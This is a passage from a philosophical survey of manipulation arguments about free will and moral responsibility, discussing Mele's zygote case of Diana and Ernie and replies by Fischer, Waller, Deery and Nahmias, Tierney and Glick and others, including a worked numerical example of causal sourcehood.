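
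How much a compatibilist gives up by calling Ernie responsible depends on how strongly his story affects her. If she has no reaction to it, a condition Mele discusses as "intuition deficit disorder", she gives up nothing, but she cannot then cite the case in support of her view. Calling Ernie responsible keeps compatibilism consistent, but pointing out that he meets her conditions for responsibility gives a reflective agnostic no new reason to accept it, because the agnostic is wondering whether those conditions are enough.

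### Explaining the impression away

The hard line would be more convincing with an explanation of why so many people judge, mistakenly on this view, that Ernie is not responsible. Fischer offers one in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility*, his critical notice of Mele's book *Manipulated Agents*. He calls it an "error theory", an explanation of why a mistaken claim appeals to people. De Marco and Cyr report that in earlier work, from 2017, Fischer argued that people who excuse Ernie have noticed that he lacks autonomy, and that responsibility does not require autonomy.

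Autonomy is, roughly, governing one's own life. A man whose father groomed him from infancy to run the family firm may never have directed his own life, but people would still blame him if he embezzled from the pension fund. Fischer proposes that Ernie is in a similar position, and that people who think he isn't responsible are confusing responsibility with autonomy. The proposal also fits Kearns's stories, because the Ernie who rebels against Diana's plan seems much more autonomous. Its weakness is that someone can understand the difference between autonomy and responsibility, agree that the embezzler deserves blame, and still think that Ernie deserves none.

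Another suggestion is that people blame Diana and feel that no blame is left for Ernie. That feeling would be mistaken, because a gangster who orders a killing and the gunman who carries it out can both be fully to blame. Mele responds by changing the story so that Diana is "stark raving mad" and not responsible for anything. If Ernie still seems blameless, the reason cannot be that people blame Diana instead.

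### Whether Diana needs special circumstances

Huoranszki (2021) raises a different challenge in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency*. He allows that Ernie may not be responsible but denies that determinism has anything to do with it. On his view, a person's lack of control over his zygote undermines his responsibility only in exceptional conditions, and determinism does not ensure that those conditions ever occur.

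Like Schlosser, Huoranszki stresses how little a single cell can determine. Determinism is a thesis about the whole universe, and Ernie's body interacts with its surroundings for thirty years. By the end, his body shares no atoms with the cell. Diana succeeds only if nothing in those years cancels the cell's influence on the fire.

Huoranszki compares this to voting. Suppose that whenever Ernie votes, everyone else happens to be evenly split, so his vote decides the result. Diana controls how he votes and gets every outcome she wants. Ernie is in effect a dictator, but only because of an unlikely distribution of other people's preferences, and nobody would conclude that majority rule is dictatorship. Huoranszki thinks it is equally wrong to blame determinism for what Diana can do to Ernie.

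He is right that Diana could not bring about just any action in just any deterministic world. There may be no cell that would grow, in Mary's town, into a man who burns down that warehouse. But the argument doesn't depend on her having that much power. The reply to Schlosser applies here too. In a deterministic world, the cell that the cashier came from, placed in its surroundings, was already going to lead to the theft. A goddess who wanted that theft could have put an identical cell in the same place at the same moment and left all the other conditions as they were. The conditions are exceptional only if she chooses the deed first and then has to find a cell that will produce it.

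Huoranszki makes a stronger point by imagining Diana's design in a world without determinism. Her zygote will very probably grow into a man who does A, and otherwise it will grow into a man who fails to do A only because he has developed a compulsion against it. If Diana's control excuses Ernie in the original story, he is not responsible in either case here. Yet nobody would infer that indeterminism rules out responsibility. This suggests that design can excuse people even without determinism, but it does not show that determinism is harmless to responsibility. An incompatibilist can reply that most indeterministic worlds contain no such arrangement, whereas every deterministic world leaves everyone with only one possible future.

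### Excusing one person and excusing everyone

Latham and Tierney (2022), in *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism*, start from the fact that Diana designs one man, while determinism applies to everybody. They draw on P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". For Strawson, to be responsible is to be a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. People sometimes suspend these attitudes towards a particular person and treat him as someone to manage or cure. Strawson thought they could never do this to everyone, because ordinary friendships and families depend on these attitudes.

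People can excuse Ernie because Diana designed him and still resent and thank everyone else. But excusing him because of determinism would commit them to excusing everyone, including themselves, and the practice of resenting and thanking people would collapse or change beyond recognition. Latham and Tierney argue that if responsibility depends on this practice, as Strawson held, then the difference matters to whether someone is responsible. A Strawsonian can therefore excuse Ernie and reject premise 2.

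An incompatibilist could try to remove the difference by supposing that designers create everyone, including the designers. Latham and Tierney reply that a Strawsonian can then reject premise 1, because excusing everyone would again destroy the practice of holding people responsible. Or the incompatibilist could suppose that Ernie is the only person whose actions are determined. He may well not be responsible in that case, since he seems to have less control than the people around him. But this would not show whether anyone is responsible in a world where everyone's actions are determined.

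Pereboom would object that people can keep meaningful relationships after they stop believing in deserved blame. Latham and Tierney answer that even he expects some changes to relationships and to blame, which is enough for their purpose. They add that anyone who defends the manipulation argument by relying on his picture of life without deserved blame needs separate arguments for that picture, so the manipulation argument would no longer threaten compatibilism by itself.

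Latham and Tierney's position has the strange consequence that whether Ernie deserves blame can depend on how many other people were designed. He may be blameless if Diana designs only him, but if designers also create everyone else, he deserves blame for the same fire, started after the same deliberation, although nothing has changed between him and Diana. Latham and Tierney accept that numbers matter. They think a practice that excused 99.9 per cent of people would probably not survive, but they do not know where to draw the line, and they think the practice could develop in several ways if half the population were manipulated. Someone who believes that what Ernie deserves depends only on him and what he did will see this as a reason to doubt Strawson's theory.

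Strawson's view may not support holding Ernie responsible either. Hard determinists believe that determinism is true and that, as a result, nobody is responsible. In *Strawsonian Hard Determinism*, Hill (2024) concedes that existing versions of hard determinism are vulnerable to Latham and Tierney's objection. But he argues that philosophers associate Strawson with opposition to hard determinism only by historical accident, and that Strawson's deepest commitments support a new version that, unlike earlier ones, does not revise our practices. If Hill is right, a Strawsonian could deny that anyone in a deterministic world is responsible and still live among other people much as before. The threat to friendships and families would then be no reason to hold Ernie responsible.

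## Can a designer's intentions change what the designed agent deserves?

Mele defends the no-difference premise by comparing two Ernies, one made by Diana and the other conceived in the ordinary way. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, call the undesigned man Bernie. Ernie and Bernie are intrinsic duplicates, which means they are exactly alike in themselves and differ only in origin or surroundings, as two AI systems with identical weights might.

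Intrinsic duplicates can deserve different treatment. If two of them each leave a café with an umbrella, one may have stolen it while the other has taken his own. Facts about other people's minds can matter too, since a surgeon may operate on a patient who has agreed but not on one who has refused. But in both examples, the outside fact changes what the person has done. Ernie and Bernie have done the same thing to the same competitor, and neither has heard of Diana. Anyone who thinks Ernie deserves less blame than Bernie must explain how Diana's intention, thirty years before the fire, could reduce it.

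### From John and Mary to Diana

Fischer thinks that it could not. He begins with a couple, John and Mary, who do not want a child. Their contraception fails, they decide to have the baby, and they name him Ernie. Their universe is deterministic, and thirty years later this Ernie does A while meeting every plausible compatibilist condition for acting freely. Fischer is inclined to call him responsible. He admits that this verdict needs a separate argument for compatibilism, but he thinks it very clear that the circumstances of Ernie's conception have nothing to do with it. He then changes the couple's state of mind in stages:

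- John and Mary want a baby and do not use contraception.
- They have detailed wishes about the child they hope to create.
- They have sex at a particular moment because they believe that this will ensure that Ernie behaves as he later does.
- They also intend it to lead to his doing A thirty years later.

Fischer's verdict stays the same throughout, because he thinks Ernie's responsibility depends on what happens in and around him when he acts. He adds that it cannot matter whether the couple intend to create a zygote with certain properties or a certain individual. Diana can therefore take the couple's place, and her intentions should be as irrelevant as theirs.

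Fischer's second story takes place in a fertility clinic that does not have enough zygotes for everyone. Mary and another woman stay overnight. A random-number generator picks Mary, and a robot with no conscious states or goals installs the zygote while she sleeps. From then on, a fully deterministic process leads to Ernie's doing A. In a variation, Diana slips into the clinic and installs the zygote herself, with detailed intentions for Ernie's future, and everything else is the same. Fischer does not see how this could make Ernie any less responsible.

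Someone who starts with Diana, and judges that her Ernie is not responsible, can use the no-difference premise to excuse everyone in a deterministic world. Someone who starts with John and Mary can use the same premise to hold Diana's Ernie responsible. Fischer finds nothing in Mele's argument that favours either starting point, so he calls the result a "dialectical stalemate". He compares it to the dispute over scepticism. A person who starts from the fact that she can't rule out being a brain in a vat may conclude that she knows nothing about the world around her, while a person who starts from the fact that she has hands will conclude that she does know something about it. Fischer claims only that people who already have reasons to be compatibilists need not think that Diana's case counts against their view. He does not think that John and Mary's case supports compatibilism.

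However, the stages leave out the designer's control over the outcome. A reader who imagines John and Mary timing their intercourse to produce an arsonist will probably think that they are deluded and that the plan would work only by luck. If Fischer gives them Diana's knowledge, so that they would have chosen another moment if they had wanted a different deed, a reader who excuses Diana's Ernie may well excuse theirs too.

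The clinic story differs from Mele's in a similar way. In the clinic, Diana installs an existing cell that the robot would have installed anyway. Mele's Diana builds a cell to suit her purpose, and would have built a different one for a different purpose. Some philosophers therefore ask whether she, rather than Ernie, is the causal source of the fire. Fischer's stories make it plausible that someone's intention doesn't affect Ernie's responsibility if that person has no power over the result, but Mele's Diana has that power.

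### Todd's narrower argument

Todd replied to Fischer in 2013 with the narrower version of the zygote argument, which drops "because" from premise 1. This version leaves open why Ernie isn't responsible, so Todd can agree with Fischer that Diana's intentions don't affect what Ernie deserves. As Schlosser quotes him, the manipulation "does no work in making the agent unfree", but it can help people see that something else makes the agent unfree. Todd can then say that John and Mary's Ernie seems responsible because nothing in their story draws attention to the causes that fixed his life before it began.

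Schlosser finds this odd. If Diana's plan prompts people to excuse Ernie but does not itself excuse him, Schlosser thinks they should start to doubt their reaction. Todd could answer that something must excuse Ernie, and that if Diana does not, only determinism is left. Schlosser objects that this answer assumes Diana's part is irrelevant, an assumption that leads straight to incompatibilism and that an opponent has no reason to grant.

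One could try Todd's version on someone undecided about compatibilism by describing Ernie's case to her and then telling her that Diana's plan is not what makes him blameless. If she still excuses him, she has a reason to excuse Bernie as well. If she no longer feels sure, she was probably reacting to the plan, and the stalemate remains. Todd thinks the argument may well convince such a person, but Schlosser thinks it may just as well confuse her.

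Despite their differences, Fischer and Todd both treat Ernie and Bernie as equally responsible. Several compatibilists think this is a mistake. According to Pereboom, one prominent view is that a person deserves blame only if nobody has intentionally manipulated or determined him to act. Pereboom notes that Fischer does not hold this view.

### Waller's condition

Robyn Repko Waller argued in 2014 that Diana's intention does reduce what Ernie deserves. On the principle she defends, which De Marco and Cyr quote, a person deserves less blame or praise for an action than she otherwise would if:

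1. another agent effectively intends her to perform it;
2. that agent intervenes and so brings it about that she performs it; and
3. she did not intentionally bring it about that the other agent has this intention.

An intention is effective, at a minimum, if the intended action happens. Ernie meets all three conditions because Diana intended the fire and it happened, she intervened by assembling the zygote, and Ernie did nothing to give her the idea. The third condition prevents people from excusing themselves by asking someone to tempt them. For example, a burglar who fears that he will lose his nerve and asks a friend to egg him on cannot then use the friend's influence as an excuse. Nobody intended Bernie to start a fire, so his blame is not reduced, and Waller concludes that premise 2 is false.

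Waller added the second clause because of cases like this one. Tom notices that someone has left the office safe open. He knows that his colleague Sam will steal the cash, and he leaves the safe open because he wants this to happen. Sam seems no less to blame than if Tom had never noticed. Waller accepts that the same is true of Ernie if Diana merely finds the right zygote already in Mary and leaves it alone.

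That concession leads to a problem in Fischer's clinic example. It implies that Ernie deserves full blame for the fire if Diana watches with delight as the robot installs the zygote, but apparently less if she pushes the robot aside and installs the same zygote herself. Ernie's life is the same either way, so it is hard to see why he should deserve less blame because she installed it herself.

Waller defends her principle by considering how easily someone could have acted differently. Hanna's mother has trained her since childhood to shoplift, so she often feels the urge, although she can resist it when a police officer is in the shop. Anna has no such history. Both steal the same kind of bracelet, and Hanna seems less to blame. According to Waller, this is because much more would have to be different for Hanna to leave the bracelet alone than for Anna. She claims the same is true of Ernie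 compared with Bernie.

But Hanna has a habit that Anna lacks, so the two are not intrinsic duplicates. Hanna would find the habit just as hard to break if she had picked it up from friends who had no plans for her. Ernie and Bernie have identical habits, and a night watchman at the warehouse would deter both of them or neither. More of the world might have to be different for Ernie to refrain, because Diana would have allowed for the watchman when she designed the zygote. That shows how reliable her plan was, but not that Ernie found it any harder than Bernie to go home.

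De Marco and Cyr object that the principle also covers ordinary influence. Suppose that Carl, who has sworn off snacks, eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggests it. He meets all three conditions, so the principle implies that he deserves less blame for breaking his resolution. Waller can reply that the reduction is tiny. Yet many people think that Ernie is much less responsible than Bernie, and Waller's three conditions do not explain why Ernie's blame should be reduced more than Carl's. Waller suggests that it should be because Diana's design dictates everything Ernie does, whereas the friend influences a single snack. De Marco and Cyr answer that Diana might have had no wishes about Ernie's other actions. It is also unclear why her plans for the rest of his life should lower his blame for the fire.

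### Other ways to make the plan matter

Gideon Yaffe suggested in 2003 that manipulators limit their victims' options in a way that blind causes do not. He imagines a captor who raises someone in a dark room to make him docile, and a second person who ends up in similar conditions through misfortune alone. If the first prisoner began to rebel, his captor would try to correct him. Nobody would interfere if the second did, so more possible lives are open to him.

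Diana does not watch over Ernie like this, and she could die right after making the zygote. De Marco and Cyr suggest that Yaffe might count her planning as correction in advance, since she considered everything that could divert Ernie and chose a zygote for which none of it would. But they also point out that in Frankfurt's example, Black stands ready to correct Jones, and Jones still seems responsible. To avoid excusing Jones, Yaffe would have to require, as Waller does, that the manipulator actually intervene.

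In 2015, Eric Christian Barnes argued that Ernie lacks creativity. He holds that a fully free person must, in at least one nearby possible situation, act in a way that his community has not communicated to him. Barnes counts Diana as part of Ernie's community because she shapes his development, so Ernie is not being creative in this sense when he starts the fire. De Marco and Cyr doubt that someone can communicate an idea by arranging the atoms of a cell. Ernie and Bernie also think up the fire in exactly the same way, so if Bernie's thinking is creative, Ernie's is no less inventive.

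### Schlosser and the arranged life

Schlosser also rejects premise 2, but without a principle about intentions. He rejects it because Diana fitted Ernie's zygote to all the circumstances that would shape him. He considers the reply that a person's responsibility never depends on whether someone else arranged their circumstances, and he grants that it often does not. For example, Diana arranges a situation in which Eduard, who was conceived and grew up in the normal way, will make and then break a promise. Eduard seems as responsible as he would be if he had met that situation by chance.

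Schlosser's explanation is that the situation only brings out a character that Eduard already has. Other circumstances form a person's character, as many do in childhood, or transform it later in ways for which the person is partly responsible. Schlosser's intuition is that Eduard would not be responsible if Diana had arranged all of these too, so that he would do what she wanted. Schlosser extends this verdict to Ernie.

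If Schlosser is right, compatibilists gain more from his argument than from Fischer's. Fischer accepts premise 2, so an incompatibilist can answer him that ordinary people lack responsibility just as Ernie does, an answer that Schlosser's argument rules out. Schlosser grants that prominent compatibilist theories do not distinguish Ernie from Bernie, but he takes this as a sign that they need a further condition to exclude lives arranged as Ernie's was.

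Like the argument about Ernie, this one is weakest when its subject is compared with someone whose life nobody arranged. If Eduard had the same parents, schools and accidents by chance, the only difference from the Eduard whom Schlosser excuses would be that nobody wanted the result. Schlosser relies on intuition to show that this difference matters, and people who share Fischer's intuition about John and Mary will not be persuaded.

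### Storms and machines

If people are excused because of another agent's will, the same change in a person should not excuse her when no agent caused it. De Marco and Cyr test this with Natalie, who was as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passed over her house one night and gave her a killer's values. She wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. Mele has discussed natural forces of this kind since 1995, and De Marco and Cyr expect many people to excuse Natalie just as they excuse Sally. Waller's principle gives no reason to excuse her, since only Natalie intended the killing. Philosophers who focus on the manipulator often willingly accept that she is responsible.

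Xiaofei Liu defended this kind of answer in 2022 with a story that De Marco quotes. A machine that nobody designed or controls sends out random radio signals, which give a man called Plum his character and values and prompt him to think in particular ways. Plum still meets all the compatibilist conditions for responsibility, and he plans and commits a murder. Liu sees no relevant difference between Plum and anyone else in a deterministic world, and concludes that compatibilists should hold Plum responsible.

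Liu then presents a dilemma for compatibilists who excuse Sally because the psychologists bypassed her control over her mental life. If they excuse Plum, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic world and give up compatibilism. If they blame him, they must also blame a Plum whose signals come from a manipulator, which commits them to the hard line.

De Marco replies that the story could describe two different cases. In the strong version, the signals suddenly replace Plum's values, which had ruled out even a desire to kill, and leave none of them to restrain him. By Mele's negative condition he is not responsible, but ordinary people in a deterministic world undergo nothing like this, so excusing Plum does not excuse them. In the weak version, the signals merely prompt him, much as a provoking remark from a friend might. He is then responsible, and it is not hard to accept that he would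 be even if a person had sent the signals. Many cases fall between these two, and De Marco suggests that blame may decrease as the change becomes more severe.

This answer works for Plum because the strong signals turn him into a different kind of person, but it does not help with Ernie, whom nobody changed. If a storm replaces Sally's psychologists, a kind woman still wakes up with a killer's values. If chance replaces Diana, the result is Bernie, an ordinary man in a deterministic world. A compatibilist can therefore excuse Sally without mentioning anybody's intentions, but one who wants to excuse Ernie and blame Bernie can appeal only to Diana's role. Fischer does not need that appeal because, as De Marco and Cyr note, he excused Sally but not Ernie in 2016.

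### Foreseeing the fire without intending it

A designer may also know that an agent will do something she does not want him to do. Suppose that Diana wants Ernie to rescue a child from a river when he is forty. She works out that only one zygote will grow into a man who does this, and that he will also burn down a warehouse at thirty. She regrets the fire but creates the zygote anyway. The zygote and her knowledge of what it will lead to are the same as in the original story, but the fire is now a side effect that she foresees without intending.

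Under Waller's principle, this Ernie deserves less praise for the rescue, but Diana's role doesn't reduce his blame for the fire. If Diana had wanted the fire and regarded the rescue as a side effect, he would deserve less blame for the fire, and her role wouldn't reduce his praise for the rescue. Yet Ernie's two actions are the same in both stories. Many moral philosophers think that intending harm is worse than merely foreseeing it, but they use this distinction to judge the person who has the intention, whereas here it would have to change what someone else deserves.

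De Marco and Cyr use variations on Sally's story to raise a related difficulty. In one, Sally kills George as the psychologists intended, and then kills another neighbour, Henry, because he saw her disposing of the body. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw the second killing. In another, they go to the wrong address and give a killer's values to Sally instead of to the woman they had chosen. De Marco and Cyr suspect that people who excuse Sally in the original story will also excuse her in these cases, but Waller's principle does not apply to these killings.

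A defender could extend the principle to cover actions similar to the intended one. De Marco and Cyr answer with a case in which psychologists wanted Sally to bake her neighbour a pie but turned her into a murderer by mistake. The killing does not resemble what they intended, but Sally seems no more responsible for it than if they had intended it.

A compatibilist could instead count foresight as well as intention, so that Ernie deserves less blame for the fire if Diana foresaw it, whether or not she wanted it. But her foresight seems to affect Ernie no more than her wishes do. If she had made the same cell carelessly, with no idea what it would become, Ernie would have lived the same life. If a careless Diana also reduces Ernie's blame, then so do John and Mary, and everyone who has parents deserves less blame. A compatibilist who accepts this is close to incompatibilism.

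### The price of each answer

De Marco and Cyr think that every existing view of manipulation has some counterintuitive consequence. If Diana's intentions matter, a court that wanted to punish Ernie as he deserved would need evidence about what the goddess wanted. If she turned out to have been aiming at the rescue, he would be more to blame for the fire.

Someone who holds this view may also have to blame Natalie for what the storm made her do. They could avoid this by adopting two conditions, excusing Natalie because the storm bypassed her control over her mental life and excusing Ernie because of Diana. That would fit more people's reactions, but it would not explain why Diana's wishes should count in Ernie's favour.

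Someone who thinks the designer's intentions are irrelevant has to treat Ernie and Bernie alike, either by excusing Bernie, whom nobody designed, or by holding Ernie responsible.

A compatibilist who takes the hard line can at least blame Diana too. In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg argues that a person can be fully blameworthy for what someone else freely does, simply by intentionally creating the conditions for it and thereby causing it. People who feel that Diana's plan must matter can then hold it against her without concluding that Ernie deserves less blame.

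## Whose act explains the deed: the designer's or the agent's?

Waller's condition separates Ernie from Bernie by what Diana intended. In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias gave compatibilists a different reason to reject the no-difference premise. They argued that the fire depends more firmly on Diana's decision than on Ernie's, whereas what Bernie does doesn't depend that firmly on anything in his past. This claim is causal, so one can test it by asking what would have happened if things had gone differently.

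### Finding causes by changing things

Deery and Nahmias rely on interventionism, a theory that identifies causes by what happens when something changes them. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing it back up does not prevent the storm, so the needle does not cause the storm. Flipping a switch, however, does change whether a lamp is lit. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X would reliably change Y while the background and whatever normally brings X about are left alone. Philosophers call such a change to X an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention need not involve human action, so lightning flipping the switch could count as one.

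By this test, Ernie's decision causes the fire, because there would have been no fire if he had decided to go home. Diana's decision causes it too, because she would have made a different cell if she had wanted something else. Deery and Nahmias therefore need a way to rank causes. They use two features that Tierney and Glick call reliability and stability in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*.

A causal link is reliable if, with background conditions held fixed, many different changes to the cause would bring matching changes in the effect. De Marco and Cyr give the example of a world-class darts player. If she decides to aim for the bullseye instead of the triple twenty, the dart goes to the bullseye, whereas knowing where a beginner has decided to aim is little help in predicting where the dart will land.

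A causal link is stable if it would still hold under many different background conditions. In an example from the philosopher James Woodward, a shot to the heart and a shot to the leg may both cause death. But the leg wound kills only in special circumstances, such as when no medical help is near, so its link to the death is less stable.

### Where the source lies

Deery and Nahmias define the causal source of an event as the earlier factor with the strongest link to it, where one link is stronger than another if it is both more reliable and more stable. They add to the usual compatibilist conditions that an action must have its causal source in the decision the agent reaches through his own deliberation. They leave open whether someone who fails this condition has no responsibility or merely less.

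Bernie meets the condition. Once he has decided to burn the warehouse, he will do it in drizzle or moonlight and whatever the color of the door, although a police car would stop him. Earlier factors are less reliably connected to the fire. His conception led to it only because thirty years of schools, friends and business troubles happened to go as they did.

Ernie's decision has exactly the same link to the fire as Bernie's, but Diana's decision has a stronger one. Deery and Nahmias imagine that a man has just made his decision when his sister sends a message that she has landed on Mars. He is so proud that he forgets his plan and walks away. His deliberation could not have allowed for a message that had not yet arrived, but Diana could have foreseen it and made a different zygote. In the version in Torek's *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, she would have made sure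 that he turned off his phone earlier in the day. Her decision therefore predicts the deed in circumstances where his does not, which makes her its causal source.

An incompatibilist may object that Bernie's fire also has a stronger explanation than his decision, namely the complete state of the universe when he was conceived. His conception alone did not settle that he would start a fire, but that complete state did. No change in background conditions could break this link, because the complete state already includes them all.

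Torek answers that this link is not causal. Causation runs in one direction, but the best candidates for deterministic laws in physics run in both, so the complete state of the universe on the night of the fire fixes its state thirty years earlier just as the earlier state fixes the later one. Such laws might connect the exact second at which Alice leaves for work with a snowflake that blows off an Antarctic ice shelf two weeks later. Nobody would infer from her lack of control over the snowflake that she cannot control when she leaves, and Torek sees no better reason to infer it from a link to the past.

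If Torek is right, the complete past is not the causal source of Bernie's act. But the incompatibilist's worry was that Bernie has no say over the past or the laws, and he still has none even if their link to the fire is not causal.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world might have differed in 100 small ways between the cell's creation and the fire. Seventy of these changes come before Ernie makes up his mind, such as a different teacher or a broken arm at twelve. Thirty come between his decision and the match, such as the message from Mars, a passing police car or a damp matchbox.

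We test Ernie's decision by holding it fixed and counting how often the fire follows. If the early changes make no difference once he has decided, and ten of the late ones stop him, the fire follows in 90 cases out of 100. We test Diana's decision the same way, by holding fixed her choice that Ernie should start this fire. If she would have adjusted the cell to suit each change, the fire follows in all 100 cases. Because the fire follows Diana's choice in more cases than it follows Ernie's decision, she is the source.

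Nobody planned Bernie's fire, so the comparison is between his decision and his conception. If 65 of the 70 early changes would have turned the same cell into a man who never thinks of arson, the fire follows his conception in 5 of the early cases and 20 of the late ones. His conception therefore scores 25 and his decision scores 90, so he is the source of the fire.

A second Diana wants the same fire but would have made the same cell whatever the circumstances. Perhaps she did the calculation once and would never have checked it again. Her score is 25, the same as Bernie's conception, because the same cell meets the same changes. Ernie's decision still scores 90, and he is now the source of his own act.

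| Factor held fixed | Fire follows, 70 early changes | Fire follows, 30 late changes | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie's or Bernie's decision | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Decision of a Diana who would have adjusted | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Decision of a Diana who would not have adjusted | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Bernie's ordinary conception | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Both Dianas put the same zygote in Mary, and Ernie lives the same life under each. The verdict changes only because of what Diana would have done in circumstances that never arose. Deery and Nahmias accept this result. If Diana's decision does not have the strongest link to the act, they take the hard line. Tierney and Glick point out that defenders of manipulation arguments often replace the manipulator with a machine or force field that arises by chance, and that Deery and Nahmias have to take the hard line in those cases too.

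The verdict also depends on which changes one counts. If only the thirty late changes matter, the second Diana and Ernie both score 20. Deery and Nahmias allow for ties and suggest that the two might then share responsibility equally. But nothing in the story settles whether having a different teacher at school is a relevant change.

### Usher on control as keeping to a goal

Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, uses much the same theory of causation but reaches the opposite verdict on Ernie. He starts from what he calls teleological control, the ability to reach a goal despite obstacles. In an example he takes from William James, iron filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in their way, whereas Romeo climbs a wall built between him and Juliet.

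Control of this kind makes the link between an agent and an outcome stable, or "robust" in Usher's term. He proposes to measure robustness by holding the action fixed and finding the fraction of similar possible worlds in which the outcome still occurs. A killer who shoots his victim in the heart scores high, and one who keeps shooting until he is sure the victim is dead scores higher. One who lets the victim flee through a jungle where one traveller in ten dies scores low, and Usher thinks he is less responsible for the death if the victim dies there.

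Usher holds that a person is responsible for an outcome if she is its earliest robust source and acted to serve her long-term aims. To find the earliest source, we trace the robust causes back until we reach a point where tiny differences would have led to a different result. For most people, we stop at the person herself, because her values come from a vast number of genetic and social influences, and small changes in these would have produced different values. But a skilled indoctrinator would have produced the same values in many different circumstances, so we continue back to him. The victim's responsibility then depends on how much control she exercises compared with how much he exercises over her.

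Usher therefore takes a soft line on Pereboom's first case, where neuroscientists are ready to correct the man if he strays. He takes a hard line on Ernie, because Diana based her prediction on the actual state of the universe. Usher argues that if it had rained that day, she could have done nothing to ensure the deed. In the worked example, his Diana is the one who scores 25.

Tierney and Glick think Usher has misapplied the test. In their view, one should imagine that it rains on the day and ask whether Diana's decision would still have led to the deed. They think it would, because she would have carried out her plan a little differently. Deery and Nahmias later made explicit that an effective designer must be able to work out what would follow from various possible starting states, including ones that never occur.

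The dispute is about what causes the rain. In a deterministic universe, rain normally has causes that go back thirty years, and a goddess who knew everything about the universe at that time would have foreseen it. If the rain instead has no earlier causes and violates the laws of nature, she could not have allowed for it. The first reading, Tierney and Glick's, is more natural because Mele's Diana wants the fire and has the knowledge to bring it about. But interventionists test causes by imagining changes from outside, which fits the second reading, Usher's. So two people who accept the same theory can agree on everything that happens in Ernie's life and still disagree about whether he is responsible.

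De Marco and Cyr object that Usher, like Yaffe, has trouble with manipulators who die once their work is done. Usher can partly answer this, since he allows that programming someone's values can reduce her responsibility if it would have worked in a wide range of circumstances.

### The boss and the assassin

Deery and Nahmias require the source to rank at least as high as any rival on both reliability and stability. Tierney and Glick describe a case in which one person ranks higher on reliability and the other on stability. A mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and the assassin decides to poison the man's dinner on Thursday.

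The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause of the killing, because if she had chosen another day or method, the killing would have changed to match. The boss could decide little more than whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision is the more stable cause. An assassin who killed for fun might stay at home because she had a cold or wanted to watch a favourite film on television, but one with a contract would go out anyway, and if she failed, the boss could hire another.

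If a source must win on both counts, this murder has no source and neither the boss nor the assassin is to blame, which is absurd. One repair Tierney and Glick consider is to say that winning on either count is enough. Both men are then sources, as most people would expect. But Deery and Nahmias concede that Ernie's decision is as reliable a cause of his act as Diana's is, so Ernie is a source too. Nothing then separates him from Bernie, so the soft-line reply fails.

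Another repair is to use only one feature to settle whose act explains the deed. If that feature is reliability, the boss escapes blame because he had fewer options, which is an odd reason to excuse him. If it is stability, the assassin escapes blame because her employer was resolute.

Tierney and Glick add a case against stability in which nobody gives orders. A culpably distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, and both the distraction and the pothole were necessary for the crash. But the pothole may predict the crash across a wider range of conditions than the distraction does, in which case the pothole would be the source and the driver would not be to blame. Counting only people as sources does not solve the problem. If a careful lorry driver was nearby and the weight of her lorry made the crash far worse, her driving may have the most stable link to the accident, even though only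 the distracted driver did anything wrong.

Deery and Nahmias have a fair reply to these two cases. Their condition concerns a person's own actions, and a crash is a consequence of an action. Neither the pothole nor the lorry made the driver take his eyes off the road. He can be the source of his careless driving and so be responsible for the resulting crash, as a drunk driver is. But this reply does not help with the assassin's case, because the boss's decision did lead to her own act, the poisoning.

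A different approach is to make responsibility a matter of degree. Deery and Nahmias suggest at one point that an outside source might only reduce blame. In their example, a person walks past someone in need, and the noise of a lawnmower has a stronger link to this action than anything in the person's deliberation does. Tierney and Glick answer that the pothole should not reduce the distracted driver's blame at all, since careless drivers often crash into things. The distinction between actions and consequences can again handle the pothole case, but on this version a hired killer would still deserve less blame because her employer was persistent.

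Alternatively, being a source could come in degrees. The boss and the assassin would then both be responsible, perhaps one more than the other, and Tierney and Glick find nothing wrong with that. But Ernie and Bernie would be sources to the same degree, because their decisions are linked equally strongly to their fires. Diana may be more of a source than Ernie, but that does not reduce the degree to which he is one.

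Diana's responsibility would lower Ernie's if their degrees of responsibility had to add up to one, like shares in a company. Tierney and Glick reject this, because two people can both be fully to blame, as a gangster and his gunman are. Such a rule would also go too far, because any additional cause, however slight, would reduce Ernie's blame.

Last, Tierney and Glick consider the reply that they scored the assassin too low. She knows about the contract, and it is one of her reasons for the killing, so her decision should get credit for the stability the contract provides. But then she would match the boss on stability and exceed him on reliability, and he would escape blame. One could avoid this by choosing the causes differently, but Tierney and Glick answer that it would be circular to use a theory of responsibility to choose the causes and then use them to decide who is responsible.

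The repairs that give believable verdicts on the boss and the assassin therefore make Ernie as responsible as Bernie. The repairs that make Ernie and Bernie differ in responsibility either excuse one of the two criminals or reduce the assassin's blame.

### Luck and skill

The measure also makes the verdict depend on the manipulator's skill. De Marco and Cyr describe a trainee surgeon whose first operation succeeds by sheer luck and turns Nelida, who was as kind as Sally, into a killer. Most of his later patients die, and one survivor cannot stop thinking about petting penguins. Almost any change in the circumstances would have ruined Nelida's operation, so her decision is far more strongly linked to the murder she commits than the surgeon's is. Deery and Nahmias's account would therefore count her as the source of the murder, although people who excuse Sally will probably want to excuse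 Nelida too.

In another pair of cases, Mac drives a lorry carrying a machine that changes people's values. When he hits a rumble strip, his coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal happens to strike Claudia, asleep on a passing bus. She later kills her neighbour. If Mac was on his way to use the machine on someone else, the signal hit Claudia by chance, and she is the source of the killing. If he was on his way to do exactly this to Claudia, his decision would have led to the killing even if the cup had stayed in place, so he is the source. De Marco and Cyr find it strange that her responsibility should depend on where he was going. The account was meant to rely on a causal difference instead of the manipulator's intentions, but here the causal difference depends on those intentions.

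### Preventing the fire and blaming Ernie

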